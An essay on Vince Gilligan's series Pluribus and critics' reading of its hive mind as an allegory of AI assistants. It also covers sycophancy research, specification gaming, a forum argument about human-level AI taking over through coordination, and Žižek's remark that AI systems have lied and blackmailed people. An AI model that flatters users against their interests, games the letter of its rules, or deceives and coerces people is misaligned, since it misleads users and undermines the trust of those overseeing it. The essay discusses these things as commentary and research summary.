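# Vince Gilligan's Pluribus and its reading as an allegory of AI

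## The story and the rules the hive mind follows

*Pluribus* is an American science fiction series that Vince Gilligan created for the streaming service Apple TV. Its nine-episode first season ran from November 7 to December 24, 2025. The main character is Carol Sturka, a novelist in Albuquerque, New Mexico. She is one of 13 people who keep their own minds after an alien virus merges nearly everyone else's into one. The merged people are peaceful and permanently happy, and they want Carol to be happy too. The title comes from *e pluribus unum* ("out of many, one"), a Latin motto of the United States.

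Gilligan is best known for *Breaking Bad*, a crime drama about a chemistry teacher who starts making drugs, and its spin-off *Better Call Saul*. Before those he wrote for *The X-Files*, so *Pluribus* is a return to science fiction. He wrote the part of Carol for Rhea Seehorn, who plays her and who played the lawyer Kim Wexler in *Better Call Saul*.

Many critics and viewers saw the merged humanity as a portrait of AI assistants, conversational programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions and carry out requests. Gilligan says he was not thinking of AI. That conflicts with their reading if they mean the show is an allegory, but not if they mean only that it has applicability. An allegory is a story built so that its characters and events stand for something else throughout. Applicability means that a story is open to comparisons its author did not plan, which can be true of a story that is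 not an allegory.

Spoilers for the whole first season, including its last scene, begin here.

### From the radio signal to the atom bomb

Astronomers detect a radio transmission from about 600 light-years away and discover that it encodes a sequence of RNA, the molecule that carries the genes of many viruses. Government scientists build the sequence and test it on various organisms. About a year and a half later, an infected rat bites a researcher in an army laboratory for infectious diseases. The infection passes through the staff, who immediately begin working together to spread the virus further, apparently without needing to discuss it.

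A month after that, Carol comes home from a book tour with Helen, her wife and manager. Carol writes romantasy (romance novels in fantasy settings). Her books sell well, but she despises them and the people who love them. She and Helen are outside a bar when planes fly over in formation, trailing an aerosol. Everyone around Carol starts to convulse, and Helen falls and hits her head. Carol drives her to a hospital, but the doctors are convulsing too, and Helen dies. Then the convulsions stop, and strangers gather around Carol and address her by name.

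At home she finds a television channel showing a man at the White House podium and a message asking her personally to call. The man explains that the virus has joined humanity into a single mind, that she is one of a dozen people it did not affect (the count later rises to 13), and that the joined people hope to "fix" this. The event is called the Joining, the joined people are the Others, and the 13 exceptions are the immune.

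The next morning the Others send Carol a companion, Zosia (Karolina Wydra), who looks like the love interest of Carol's novels as Carol had first imagined the character. Only Helen knew about that early version. Carol learns from Zosia that more than 886 million people, roughly a tenth of humanity, died during the Joining. She asks to meet the immune people who speak English, and the Others fly them to Bilbao, Spain.

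Carol expects allies but finds people who are mostly content. Four of them have brought relatives who now belong to the Others but whom they still treat as family. A fifth, Koumba Diabaté (Samba Schutte), arrives on Air Force One with a party of models and is enjoying himself immensely. The Others provide everything the immune could need and are scrupulously gentle, and nobody in the group wants Carol's help undoing any of it. The meeting ends badly, and most of the immune later vote to keep her out of their video calls.

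Carol investigates alone. She asks whether the Joining can be reversed and gets no answer. She steals sodium thiopental, a supposed truth drug, tests it on herself, and then slips it into Zosia's hospital drip while Zosia is recovering from a grenade blast. Zosia's heart stops as she struggles not to speak. All the joined people in Albuquerque then leave the city, and a recorded message tells Carol they need some space from her. In the empty city she notices many milk cartons, traces their contents to a food plant, and finds a warehouse full of shrink-wrapped human body parts. She drives to Las Vegas to warn Koumba, who already knows and has heard the explanation.

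Manousos Oviedo (Carlos-Manuel Vesga), a Colombian living in Paraguay, is the one other person who shares Carol's hostility to the Others. He has shut himself in the office of a storage facility and raids the lockers for food rather than take anything from them. After receiving one of Carol's video messages, he drives north to meet her. At the Darién Gap, the roadless jungle between Colombia and Panama, the Others offer to take him and his car to her. He refuses because he considers everything they could offer him stolen, then burns the car and enters the jungle on foot. He falls onto a spiny palm, collapses from the wounds, and survives because the Others rescue him.

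Carol holds out alone for more than a month, then paints a message on the street asking the Others to come back. Zosia returns, the two become lovers, and Carol starts writing again. She tells Zosia she knows the Others are trying to distract her from looking for a cure, but she goes along with it for a while.

Manousos turns up in the finale and finds Carol much less willing to help than she was in her video. He thinks that if nobody can reverse the Joining, he and Carol must kill the Others, and he tests a radio frequency that sends Zosia and the rest of them into seizures. Carol stops him with a shotgun. He asks whether she wants to save the world or get the girl, and she leaves with Zosia for two weeks of travel. At a ski lodge, Zosia tells her something, explained below, that ends the affair. Carol has Zosia take her home by helicopter, with an atom bomb in a large crate slung underneath,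 and tells Manousos that she is ready to help.

### What the Others will and will not do

The Others behave very consistently, and most arguments about what they stand for depend on the details of their behavior. Carol learns their rules bit by bit, some from what the Others tell her and some from what happens when she pressures them.

The Others share all their memories. An early sign comes in the first episode, "We Is Us", when two children from next door remind Carol where she hides her spare key. In the second, "Pirate Lady", Zosia explains that every joined person has access to what every other joined person knows or ever knew. This includes people who joined before they died. Helen was briefly part of the shared mind before her death, so the Others have her memories of her marriage to Carol, and Carol cannot bear to hear them speak for Helen. The sharing also makes "Zosia" an awkward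 name to use, because the body belonged to a particular woman but the mind that talks through it is the same one that talks through every other joined person.

The Others grant almost any request. The first extravagant example is Koumba's aircraft in "Pirate Lady". The third episode, "Grenade", is mostly about finding the limit. When Carol complains that her local grocery store is empty, the Others restock it immediately, and when she sarcastically asks for a hand grenade, they bring her a live one. They also confirm that they would supply an atom bomb, and in the finale they do. When a request concerns two of the immune, the Others will not choose between them, so Koumba has to ask Carol when he wants to take Zosia to Las Vegas as a sexual companion.

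The rule that the Others do not lie is Carol's own conclusion, from the list of facts she draws up in the fourth episode, "Please, Carol". They can still withhold information, and in the same episode they refuse to tell her whether the Joining is reversible, even with the drug in Zosia's blood and her life at risk. The rule matters to viewers as well as to Carol because much of what anyone knows about the Others comes from the Others themselves. Nothing in the first season shows that Carol is wrong, but if she is, several of the other rules are doubtful too.

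The Others will not kill any animal or plant. "Pirate Lady" presents them as generally nonviolent, and the sixth episode, "HDP", gives the details. Koumba plays Carol a recording explaining that the Others cannot slaughter livestock or harvest crops, and so do not have enough to eat. They make up part of the shortfall with "human-derived protein", the HDP of the title, which comes from people who have already died. The warehouse was used for this purpose. The rule covers only what the Others do directly. It did not prevent the Joining, which killed hundreds of millions, and it does not stop them from giving Carol a nuclear weapon when she is angry and might use it on them.

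Carol's anger hurts the Others. When she rages at Zosia in "Pirate Lady", Zosia and every other joined person on Earth go into convulsions, and about 11 million people die. Carol did not know this could happen and is horrified, but later in the episode she loses her temper again and causes a second global seizure. The Others do not punish her for either seizure or for the drugging. In the fifth episode, "Got Milk", they move out of range but continue to meet her requests from a distance. Laxmi, another of the immune, phones to berate Carol for what she has done, and the Others never reproach her as harshly. In the ninth episode, "La Chica o El Mundo" ("The Girl or the World"), Manousos deliberately causes the same kind of seizure with a radio frequency.

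The one thing the Others want for themselves is for everybody to join. They announce this in the first telephone call of "We Is Us", and in "Pirate Lady" Zosia describes it as a biological imperative, more like breathing than a policy. They will give Carol anything she likes except their agreement to leave her as she is. In the eighth episode, "Charm Offensive", Zosia tells Carol that the Others also plan to build a giant antenna and send the signal on to other planets, presumably as someone once sent it to Earth.

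### Consent and the frozen eggs

For most of the season, the Others want to convert the immune but do not know how. In "HDP", Koumba tells Carol that they can now take stem cells from an immune person, use them to tailor the virus to that person, and administer it. They need the person's consent to do this. Carol immediately calls to refuse and believes that her refusal keeps her safe. That belief is a good part of why she can later let Zosia back into her life, even though the Others still want to convert her.

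The method works on Kusimayu, an immune teenager in a Peruvian village, in the opening of "La Chica o El Mundo." She willingly inhales her custom virus while her neighbors chant around her, has a seizure, and wakes up joined. The chanting stops immediately, and she and the rest of the village let their animals loose and walk away, because the Others no longer need the village or its songs to persuade anyone.

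A flashback in "Grenade" mentions in passing that Carol had some of her eggs frozen, more than seven years before the Joining. At the ski lodge, Zosia, following the rule against lying, admits that the Others now have those eggs, are working to derive stem cells from them, and expect Carol's virus to be ready in about a month. They don't need Carol's permission because they can do this without touching her.

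The Others' rule turns out to be narrower than Carol assumed, so they have not exactly broken it. She thought her refusal meant they could not make her one of them, but they evidently took it to mean only that they could not remove cells from her body. Once they had cells that somebody had removed years earlier, her refusal no longer stopped them. They are open about this when it comes up, and show no sign of thinking that they have wronged her. Carol responds with one more request, for the bomb, and the Others grant it.

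### Reception and the second season

Critics liked the first season very much. Rotten Tomatoes, which counts favorable and unfavorable reviews, lists 99 percent of 186 reviews as favorable, and Metacritic, which averages critics' scores, gives it 87 out of 100. Those who disliked it mostly found it slow. Before the finale, Apple announced that *Pluribus* had become the most-watched series ever on its service. In September 2026 the series won six Emmys, the main American television awards (Franklin, 2026, *"Pluribus" Season 2 Filming Gets Underway*). Two came at the televised ceremony on September 14, according to the Television Academy's *Widow's Bay Carries the Day with Six Wins at 78th Emmy Awards* (2026). Gilligan won for writing and Seehorn for lead actress in a drama, her first Emmy in four nominations (Cowen, 2026, *2026 Primetime Emmy Awards*). The other four, for title music, editing,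 production design and sound mixing, were awarded earlier that month. *The Pitt* won best drama. Apple had ordered two seasons from the start, but filming on the second began only on October 31, 2026, in Albuquerque, according to the trade listing Production List. Franklin gives the same date, but it does not come from Apple. It is consistent with two other reports. Eleven days earlier, Seehorn said she expected to start "very soon" (Moss, 2026, *Pluribus favourite confirms season 2 is "bananas"*), and on November 13 Manfredi (2026), in *'Pluribus' Promotes Samba Schutte to Series Regular for Season 2*, described the season as in production. Filming is expected to end in late 2027, according to The A.V. Club's *Samba "Diabaté" Schutte upgraded to series regular on Pluribus season 2*, and Apple has set no release date.

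## The case for reading the hive mind as an AI assistant

*Pluribus* never mentions AI. The case for the AI reading rests mainly on how the Others talk to the immune. Several critics made this case within weeks of the premiere, before much of the plot had unfolded.

### The grenade, the vodka and the bomb

Most of the examples come from the third episode, "Grenade". In *Is Pluribus actually about AI?*, an article for the entertainment site Polygon, Kleinman (2025) used the episode to argue that the Others behave like ChatGPT, and asked Gilligan and Seehorn about the similarity.

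In the episode, the Others cut the power in Carol's neighborhood, and she sarcastically asks them for a hand grenade. Zosia brings a live one to the house. A friend would have heard the sarcasm, but the Others treat her words as an order, which is odd for a mind that contains billions of people's memories of being sarcastic. An AI assistant could make the same mistake despite having learned from a vast amount of sarcastic writing, because it usually gets a request as bare text and its job is to treat that text as a task. Looper's *A Writer For Apple TV's Pluribus Has Already Accepted Defeat* makes the same comparison, taking the grenade as a sign that the Others do not really grasp sarcasm. The Others resemble an assistant here only in misunderstanding Carol, since the big companies train their assistants to refuse requests for weapons.

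Carol and Zosia then have a drink together. Carol wants to complain about her situation, but Zosia tells her where the word "vodka" comes from. Looper compares this to ChatGPT's tangents, which are informative even when they don't quite answer the question. People who bring up etymology at a bad moment are usually nervous or showing off, but Zosia seems to be neither. She mentions it because it is relevant to what Carol is drinking.

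Carol assumes the grenade is a fake and pulls the pin. Zosia gets rid of it in time to save her but is badly hurt. At the hospital, Carol asks why nobody thought to give her a fake one, and a man speaking for the Others replies, "Sorry if we got that wrong, Carol." Anyone who has corrected an AI assistant will recognize the tone. The man apologizes instantly and politely, and accepts the complaint without explaining how the mistake happened.

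She then asks whether they would give her anything, even an atom bomb, and he confirms that they would. This is the best evidence in the episode for the AI reading, because it shows how little the apology meant. The Others are sorry that Carol didn't like the result, but they have not concluded that they should stop giving her weapons. AI assistants often fail in a similar way, with much lower stakes, when a user points out an error and the assistant apologizes but repeats the error in its next answer.

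### Everyone's knowledge in one voice

The broadest parallel is that the Others, like an AI assistant, combine what many people know. A large language model, the software behind an AI assistant, first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing. The result is one system that has learned from millions of authors and answers everybody. The Joining similarly combines people's memories into one mind. In his New York Times review, *Pluribus Review: From Many, What?* (2025), James Poniewozik saw in the series the lure of AI, which offers progress and plenty but requires "smooshing all human intelligence into one obsequious collective mind."

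Siegler (2025), in *'Pluribus' as AI Allegory*, worked out the comparison in more detail after watching four episodes. The virus uploads all human knowledge to a kind of cloud without anyone's consent, and any joined person can immediately draw on all of it. When one of the immune asks a question, the answer seems accurate but is often bland, because it is literally the consensus view. The lack of consent matters to people who dislike AI for how companies built it, since much of the writing that language models learned from belongs to authors who never agreed to that use.

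In a smaller example, Zosia tells Carol during a game of croquet that she cannot lose because she has "the combined knowledge of every living croquet champion." The AI Philosopher's *We Need to Talk About Pluribus* likens this to models trained on all the data their makers could find. The line also suggests why such a companion might be tiresome. A friend who is good at croquet has spent years on it and is probably worse at something else, whereas Zosia is equally good at everything without having worked for it. The AI Philosopher sees the same loss of variety on LinkedIn, where posts by different people have started to sound as if one person wrote them all.

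The Intrinsic Perspective, a newsletter by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, reverses the comparison and calls a language model a hive mind of sorts. On this view, anyone who imagines talking to all of humanity at once through a single polite speaker is imagining something close to an AI assistant, even if they don't have AI in mind. That is a good reason to expect the resemblance even though Gilligan says he didn't intend it.

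Some of the proposed parallels are weaker. Siegler describes the truth drug in Zosia's drip as prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI system will read. The scene is closer to jailbreaking, which means trying to talk an assistant out of its restrictions, and Carol's attempt fails. Ruttenberg (2025), in *Pluribus is about AI, right?*, found a better example in the second episode. The Others will not kill an animal for Koumba, but he works out that they will cooperate if he provides the meat himself. Ruttenberg compares this to prompt engineering, which means wording a request so that an assistant does what its user wants, including things it is supposed to refuse.

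### Flattery and where it comes from

Critics who make the AI comparison nearly always mention how pleasant the Others are. In "Please, Carol", a joined man named Larry praises Carol's novels. When she asks how they compare with Shakespeare, he says they are "equally wonderful". The New Republic's *In “Pluribus,” Groupthink Spells the End of Art* leaves open whether this is a utopia, in which people value books for what they mean to their readers, or a dystopia without critics. The praise is useless to Carol because she can't learn anything about her writing from a reader who likes everything.

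Siegler describes the Others' answers as "highly sycophantic". In AI research, sycophancy means an assistant's tendency to flatter or agree with its user at the expense of truth or the user's good. The fault is well documented, and its cause is fairly well understood.

A model that has only learned to predict text is not much use as an assistant. To improve it, developers show people pairs of answers to the same question and ask which they prefer. They use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much people will like an answer. Then they adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher with the reward model. But people's approval is an imperfect guide to what is good for them. If people even slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score those answers higher, and the assistant learns to agree, even if nobody asked for flattery.

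*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong, Korbak et al., 2023) analyzed a set of human preferences that developers had used for training and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. It also found that assistants often apologized for correct answers when a user merely questioned them. The apology in the hospital resembles this behavior, except that Carol's complaint is justified.

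A public example came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and started withdrawing it three days later because it was too flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes probably weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some of OpenAI's own testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released the update because the users who tried it in advance seemed to like it.

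OpenAI said that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This makes "Grenade" a more exact parallel than the scene about Shakespeare, because Carol says something rash while furious and the Others help her act on it.

Sycophancy also affects the people who receive it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues, 2025) first compared 11 AI models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when the users described manipulating or deceiving someone. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The set included only cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of them.

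The same researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people read an AI model's response to a conflict they were asked to imagine themselves in. In the other, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model. Those who got sycophantic answers were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. But they also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured stated intentions shortly after brief contact with a model, so they can't show how anyone behaved later. They do show why sycophancy is hard to get rid of, because the people it misleads tend to like it, and a company that judges its model by satisfaction or return visits will count that as success.

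Carol's anger sends all of the Others into convulsions and has killed millions, so they have an unusually strong reason to keep her happy, even without a reward model. This probably affects how they talk to her. It can't fully explain how eager they are to please her, though, since they were already trying to in the first telephone call, before her anger had hurt anyone.

### Getting attached, and getting used to it

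In TechRadar's *I write about AI for a living*, an editor who covers AI assistants every day saw their "customer-service smile" in the Others. His main concern is what happens to people who always have something kind to talk to. When ChatGPT went down in 2025, TechRadar asked its readers how they were coping and received hundreds of emails, many from people who were desperate without it. Later that year, OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT with GPT-5, which was less warm and agreeable, and a lot of users felt that a friend's personality had changed. The emails show that this attachment can be strong, but not how common it is, because people who write in about an outage are not typical users.

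The article came out when only two episodes were available and Carol was still refusing every attempt at an emotional connection. TechRadar asked how long it would be before she accepted the hive mind as a friend. She holds out for seven episodes, but being left alone in Albuquerque makes her so lonely that she begs the Others to return, and she then falls in love with Zosia. This is good evidence for the reading, because the critic identified the danger from the Others' manner alone, before the plot showed it.

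Johnston's Inverse article *Is Pluribus Actually About AI?* returns to the question in discussing the eighth episode, "Charm Offensive", when Carol's feelings for Zosia have become obvious. The closest comparison here is with AI assistants that people use as romantic partners. The Others chose Zosia because she looks like the love interest Carol originally imagined for her novels, much as a user of a companion service can specify a partner's appearance and personality. Carol's feelings change little even though she knows why Zosia was chosen.

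Laxmi, one of the immune people Carol meets in Bilbao, treats her joined son, Ravi, as the boy he was before. Ruttenberg connects this with what the writer Adam Becker calls digital pareidolia. Pareidolia is the habit of seeing faces in clouds or wallpaper, and Becker extends the idea to seeing a person in a program like ChatGPT. Ruttenberg sympathizes with Laxmi, and thinks Carol resists more easily partly because she already had few ties to other people.

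The other immune characters get used to the new arrangement. Josh Rosenberg, writing in Esquire after the premiere (*The 'Pluribus' Premiere Absolutely Blew Me Away*, 2025), read the series as an allegory of humanity's "bizarre acceptance" of AI. The Bilbao meeting is the clearest example. Hundreds of millions of people have just died, and the Others intend to make everyone in the room join as soon as they learn how. Most of the immune are content anyway because the Others serve them so well. Koumba, for instance, has Air Force One. Carol is the only person at the meeting who treats any of this as an emergency, and the other immune guests find her unpleasant.

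Rosenberg was also pleased to see a story about AI that was not "solely about choosing whether to fall in love with it or kill it." Both possibilities are still part of the plot, since by the end of the season Carol has fallen in love with the hive mind and acquired an atom bomb.

Some critics blame the companies more than the users. Reactor, a science fiction magazine, describes generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video after training on large amounts of existing work) as something its owners use to "flatter you into passive acceptance" of their power. Autostraddle's *Pluribus Episode 3 Recap* likewise treats the series as an indictment of AI, big technology companies and capitalism. This part of the case is harder to support from the series itself, because the Others have no owners and sell nothing.

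### Human-level ability and a goal that does not change

A viewer on an internet forum about AI risk made a different argument after the third episode, focusing more on what the Others can do than on their manners. The viewer expected some of those manners to seem dated soon because they refer to the assistants of 2025.

As far as those episodes show, the aliens did nothing but send a signal, so everything the Others accomplish comes from knowledge and skills humans already had. They can use every leading scientist's expertise in any body, but they still don't know why a handful of people are immune and have to do research to find out. The viewer compared this to a minimal version of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do whatever people can do), in the form of a giant model that can imitate anyone but is no cleverer than the people it imitates.

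The Others suggest that an AI might not need to be far more intelligent than any human being to be a threat, although people who worry about AI often imagine one that is. The Others never disagree or compete with each other, and they don't need to persuade anyone to cooperate. With billions of ordinarily capable bodies and one purpose, they took over the world in a day, and the immune have no realistic way to take it back. The viewer pointed out that the Others are in one respect a worse threat than an AI system, because an AI system that got rid of humanity would need robots to keep the power stations running, while the Others already have people in every one.

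The later episodes fit this argument well. The Others solve the problem of immunity through what looks like ordinary laboratory work, and by the finale they have converted Kusimayu. The work takes them some time, as one would expect of human-level scientists with unlimited staff.

The same viewer was struck that the Others will agree to almost any foolish request, with a smile, but won't stop looking for a way to make the immune join. Ruttenberg goes further and argues that the helpfulness serves that aim. People who feel well looked after don't resist, so serving them is an easier way to convert them than war, for as long as it works. Ruttenberg compares this to AI companies that sell people a dream while pursuing profit and power, although he allows that the Others may sincerely want everyone to be happy.

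The season mostly supports the first version, in which the Others sincerely want to please Carol, are also going to convert her, and see no conflict between the two. If their kindness were only a tactic, we would expect them to drop it when it got in the way of the Joining. Instead, they give an atom bomb to Carol, the person most determined to stop them, and they tell her about her frozen eggs when keeping quiet would have served them better.

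That is arguably the more worrying possibility, because Carol could hope to catch a deceiver in a lie, but the Others aren't lying to her. Their use of her frozen eggs resembles what AI researchers call specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal terms of a goal or rule but defeats its purpose.

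## Where the comparison fails, and what else the series may be about

The parallels with AI assistants come mostly from a handful of conversations, but an allegory would have to hold for the whole season, and this one doesn't. Even Ruttenberg, who argues for the AI reading, accepts that the series may not be a one-to-one metaphor. Still, some of the mismatches have good answers, and others weaken only certain versions of the reading.

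### Bodies, owners and lies

Unlike ChatGPT, the Others are living people. They eat and sleep, and Carol's anger has killed millions of them. The philosopher Slavoj Žižek (2026) adds, in an essay also titled *Pluribus*, that a machine mind ought to address Carol in a single impersonal voice instead of speaking through individual bodies.

Žižek's point is easier to answer. A company can run one model in millions of conversations at once, with a different name and voice in each. Collins, in *‘Pluribus’ thoughts, Season 1, Episode 9*, hesitates between calling Zosia an individual and an "instance", a programmer's word for one running copy of a program.

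The living bodies are a bigger problem for the comparison, because Zosia's body once belonged to a person. In "Charm Offensive" she recalls a personal memory and says "I" instead of her usual "we". Ready Steady Cut's *‘Pluribus’ Episode 8 Recap* (2025) treats this as contact with the real Zosia and raises the possibility that the Joining can be undone. Gizmodo calls the same moment an almost believable illusion. The novelist Indrapramit Das, in Reactor's *Resisting the Hivemind* (2026), concludes from the finale that there is "only a chatbot made out of what was once Zosia", but allows that the woman may still be trapped inside.

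If she is, Carol's affair wrongs a person who never agreed to it. Carol seems half aware of this. Out's *How the villains in Pluribus use gay conversion therapy to take over* points out that when Carol asks about Zosia's earlier partners, both of them say "they", which spares Carol from learning whether Zosia herself was attracted to women. People who date a chatbot don't have this problem, and the AI reading leaves it out.

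Nobody owns the Others or makes money from them. The man on Carol's television tells her that nobody is in charge, or everybody is, and Zosia says that private property no longer exists. Reactor argues that corporations and empires are hive minds too, and want only to survive and grow. The Others fit that description, since they plan to spread to other planets even though they will run out of food on this one. But a company's growth makes somebody rich, which the Joining does not. The series is therefore a poor portrait of the AI industry, though this matters much less if the comparison is only with how assistants behave.

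AI models produce false statements, often with no sign of doubt, while the Others apparently never lie. Žižek notes that AI systems have already lied to people and even blackmailed them to achieve their goals. The Others do mislead people by leaving things out, as when they work on Carol's frozen eggs without telling her, and defenders of the comparison usually point to this. But omission creates a different problem from lying. Carol has to work out what she hasn't asked, but she can rely on the answers she gets, which someone using an AI assistant would have to check.

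The objection about weapons has a better reply. The Others hand them over, while AI assistants usually refuse to help with them, but developers have to add those refusals. A model trained only to be helpful would agree to much more, and the Others resemble that kind of model. They do refuse some things, such as killing an animal for Koumba or telling Carol whether the Joining can be reversed. These refusals protect animals and the Joining, but they don't protect Carol from her own bad ideas.

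The last mismatch is that people use an assistant as a tool, while the Others want to absorb them. Gerlsbeck Premet (2026), in *The End of the 'I'*, sees this absorption as the link to generative AI, which also takes individual people's ideas and work into one giant data store. The comparison only partly fits how companies train a model. A novelist whose books end up in the training data still has her own mind and can write another book or sue, all of which she would lose by joining the Others.

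Absorption fits an older idea about AI better than it fits the assistants that most of the critics had in mind. Žižek calls the series a portrait of a failed Singularity. By the Singularity he means a future in which technology lets people share their thoughts directly and merge into one mind. People who hope for that future expect to become part of the machine, so for them using it and joining it are the same thing.

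### Life inside the hive

Inkoo Kang, reviewing the series for The New Yorker, found that the AI analogy gives way to "something much less satisfying", a horror story about what the Others' kind of harmony would involve. The second half of the season partly supports her view, since the fifth and sixth episodes are largely about the Others' shortage of food and the warehouse of body parts. Those scenes are frightening because of the bodies, so it is a stretch to connect the Others' unsustainable way of life with the resources that generative AI consumes, as Reactor does.

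In "Charm Offensive", Zosia shows Carol where the Others sleep, a sports hall with hundreds of people lying side by side on flat cushions. Žižek finds it the most depressing scene in the series, and asks what could be left of flirting between people who share a mind. The AI comparison doesn't help with questions about being joined, because people who use ChatGPT don't become part of it.

But the AI analogy returns in the same episode, when Carol falls for a companion whom the Others chose to match her tastes. The finale also led critics back to AI. Das's remark about the chatbot concerns its last scenes, and the scholar Hollis Robbins, in *Embrace your lack*, used its opening in Peru to suggest how AI skeptics might live alongside language models. So Kang is right that the series changes the subject, but it does so only temporarily. Whether the horror story is less satisfying is a matter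 of taste, though a whole season of grenade jokes would probably have become tiresome.

A commenter on the AI-risk forum came to a view close to Kang's, that by the eighth episode the series depicted "extinctionist" bodhisattvas more than believable AI. In Buddhism, a bodhisattva is someone who works to free all beings from suffering. The commenter's bodhisattvas do this by force, making people kind and happy by separating them from most of their desires. Those people lose any passion strong enough to make them defend what they love, and it is doubtful whether they still love anything.

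The finale supports this. Kusimayu pets a baby goat before she joins and ignores its bleating afterward. Zosia tells Carol that the Others love Manousos, who wants nothing to do with them, as much as they love her and in the same way. Žižek quotes a line that the Christian writer G. K. Chesterton wrote against Buddhism, "Love desires personality; therefore love desires division." Plenty of Buddhists would reject Chesterton's account of them, but the line describes Carol's complaint well. She wants Zosia to love her in particular, which a mind that loves everyone equally can't do.

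An AI companion is also equally warm to everyone, so the two readings overlap here. But the commenter was thinking of the joined, who want almost nothing for themselves, while the AI reading is about the immune, who get whatever they want. If anything, an assistant strengthens its users' desires rather than removing them.

### Loneliness, convenience and work

Linda Holmes's NPR review treats loneliness as the main subject. Carol is alone even in a crowd, because the people around her have lost everything that made them particular, and she can't feel her own humanity without theirs to push against. Holmes distinguishes the freedom to decide things for yourself from the freedom to get whatever you want. Carol has a great deal of the second but finds that it doesn't make up for lacking the first.

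The Ringer (2025), in a list of nine things the series might be about, found the same problem in Carol's errands. Zosia has an excavator flown in to dig Helen's grave. The Others have to restock the grocery store for Carol, so she is only playing at shopping. Later, when the Others have left town, Carol finds the warehouse because she takes out her own trash. Koumba learned the same facts by asking, and they upset him much less. In Las Vegas, he watches Carol make a sandwich and realizes that he could make one too.

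On their New Books Network podcast, the political scientists Stephen Dyson and Jeffrey Dudas describe the third episode as "the Amazonification of everything". This reading is compatible with the AI one and somewhat wider, because an assistant that writes your emails is only one kind of convenience. ChatGPT doesn't dig graves or restock supermarkets, and a delivery company comes closer to doing that kind of physical work.

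The pandemic reading draws on some of the same scenes. The Ringer points to the deserted streets, the video calls among the immune, Carol's drinking and *Golden Girls* marathons, and her reunion with Zosia, which resembles seeing friends again after a vaccine. The mood is very close to that of the pandemic, but the disease is different, because this virus makes nearly everyone who survives it happy, and the person who suffers most from the isolation can't catch it. The comparison explains how a few episodes feel, but it has so little to do with what the Others are that it doesn't rule out the AI reading.

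Work is a richer subject. Newitz, in *The Politics of ‘Pluribus’*, observes that the series "abolishes work as we know it", and that the money, fame and achievement that gave Carol's life meaning are gone within days. The labor itself goes on. Caesura's *Answering Machines* describes Carol driving around Albuquerque and seeing the Others operate forklifts and pour concrete as before, except that they now smile. But the reasons people had for doing one job rather than another have disappeared. Any of the Others can do any task, so a former waitress can fly a plane.

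Caesura considers replaceability the real theme and the likeness to ChatGPT a coincidence, which audiences noticed because they now expect every story to be about some issue. The claim about replaceability is persuasive, but the likeness is harder to dismiss as coincidence, since replacement is one of the main things people fear from AI. Newitz also starts from work but concludes that the Others are a "spot-on metaphor" for large language models, which destroy jobs and take mental labor without paying for it. A series about replaceable people will almost inevitably apply to AI, even if it also applies to factories and call centers.

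### Conversion therapy

Only one of these comparisons comes from a character. In "Please, Carol", Carol tells Zosia that when she was 16, her parents sent her to Freedom Falls, a camp for conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation. The Others remind her of the counselors, who smiled all the time. Zosia apologizes and says the Others accept all beings equally. Carol asks why, then, they are trying to make her like themselves when they know she doesn't want it.

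*Out* follows the comparison through the season. Such camps often punish people with solitary confinement, and the Others isolate Carol for 40 days. In the finale, Zosia explains that they have to convert Carol because they love her, which is probably close to what Carol's parents told her. The isolation is the weaker parallel, because Carol had just stopped Zosia's heart and the Others had good reason to keep their distance whether or not they were copying the camp.

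*Freedom Falls*, an essay named after the camp, points out that the counselors wanted to suppress Carol's attraction to women, while the Others use it to gain access to the rest of her. The AI reading can help explain this tactic, because tailoring a companion to one customer is a technique from companion apps and not from the camps. But conversion therapy better explains what the Others ultimately want. An AI assistant adapts to its user, whereas the Others ultimately expect Carol to adapt, as the counselors did.

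### Empire and politics

Autostraddle critic Kayla Kumari Upadhyaya sees the Others as an extreme form of assimilation that replaces every culture with one, and connects them with settler colonialism. The best evidence is Kusimayu's village, where the Others drop the songs and language as soon as she joins. Pajiba adds that Kusimayu thought she was entering a new community and did not know she was ending her own.

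Manousos refuses the Others' help because, he says, everything they have is stolen. Das connects this accusation both with anticolonial politics and with the complaint that AI companies took artists' work without paying, so he treats colonialism and AI as one subject. He also finds the makeup of the Bilbao meeting awkward. None of the five immune people Carol meets there is white or American, and all of them accept the Others, which leaves a white American to stand up for the individual. Reactor traces this to the fear of foreign collectivism in *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, a 1956 film in which aliens replace people with copies. Manousos's arrival partly corrects the imbalance.

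Autostraddle's recap of the finale is harder on Carol. She settles into a comfortable life with Zosia, treats Manousos as a threat, and takes up the fight again only when the Others threaten her own body. The recap likens her to white liberals who protested against Donald Trump in 2017 and soon went back to brunch. One reader objected that Carol had just been through weeks of solitary confinement and didn't know that an ally was coming. The recap's writer replied that the criticism was mainly about what Carol did after Manousos arrived, when she left town with Zosia and showed no curiosity about what he had discovered. That seems fair, but the same criticism would apply to comfortable people under almost any regime, with or without AI.

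Critics who read the series as political disagree about whose politics it depicts. The American Spectator's *Pluribus, Another Vince Gilligan Masterpiece* treats Manousos as an anticommunist, and his question to Carol about whether it is evil to value a human being the same as an ant as the heart of the story. Gerlsbeck Premet sees in Carol the individualism of Trump's supporters and their habit of calling personal desires freedom. Carol insists on her independence while the Others keep a whole city lit so that she will feel less alone. In *‘Pluribus’*, an article for the Peabody Awards, White (2026) finds it often unclear whether Carol is a hero or a villain, and whether individualism is worth more than world peace.

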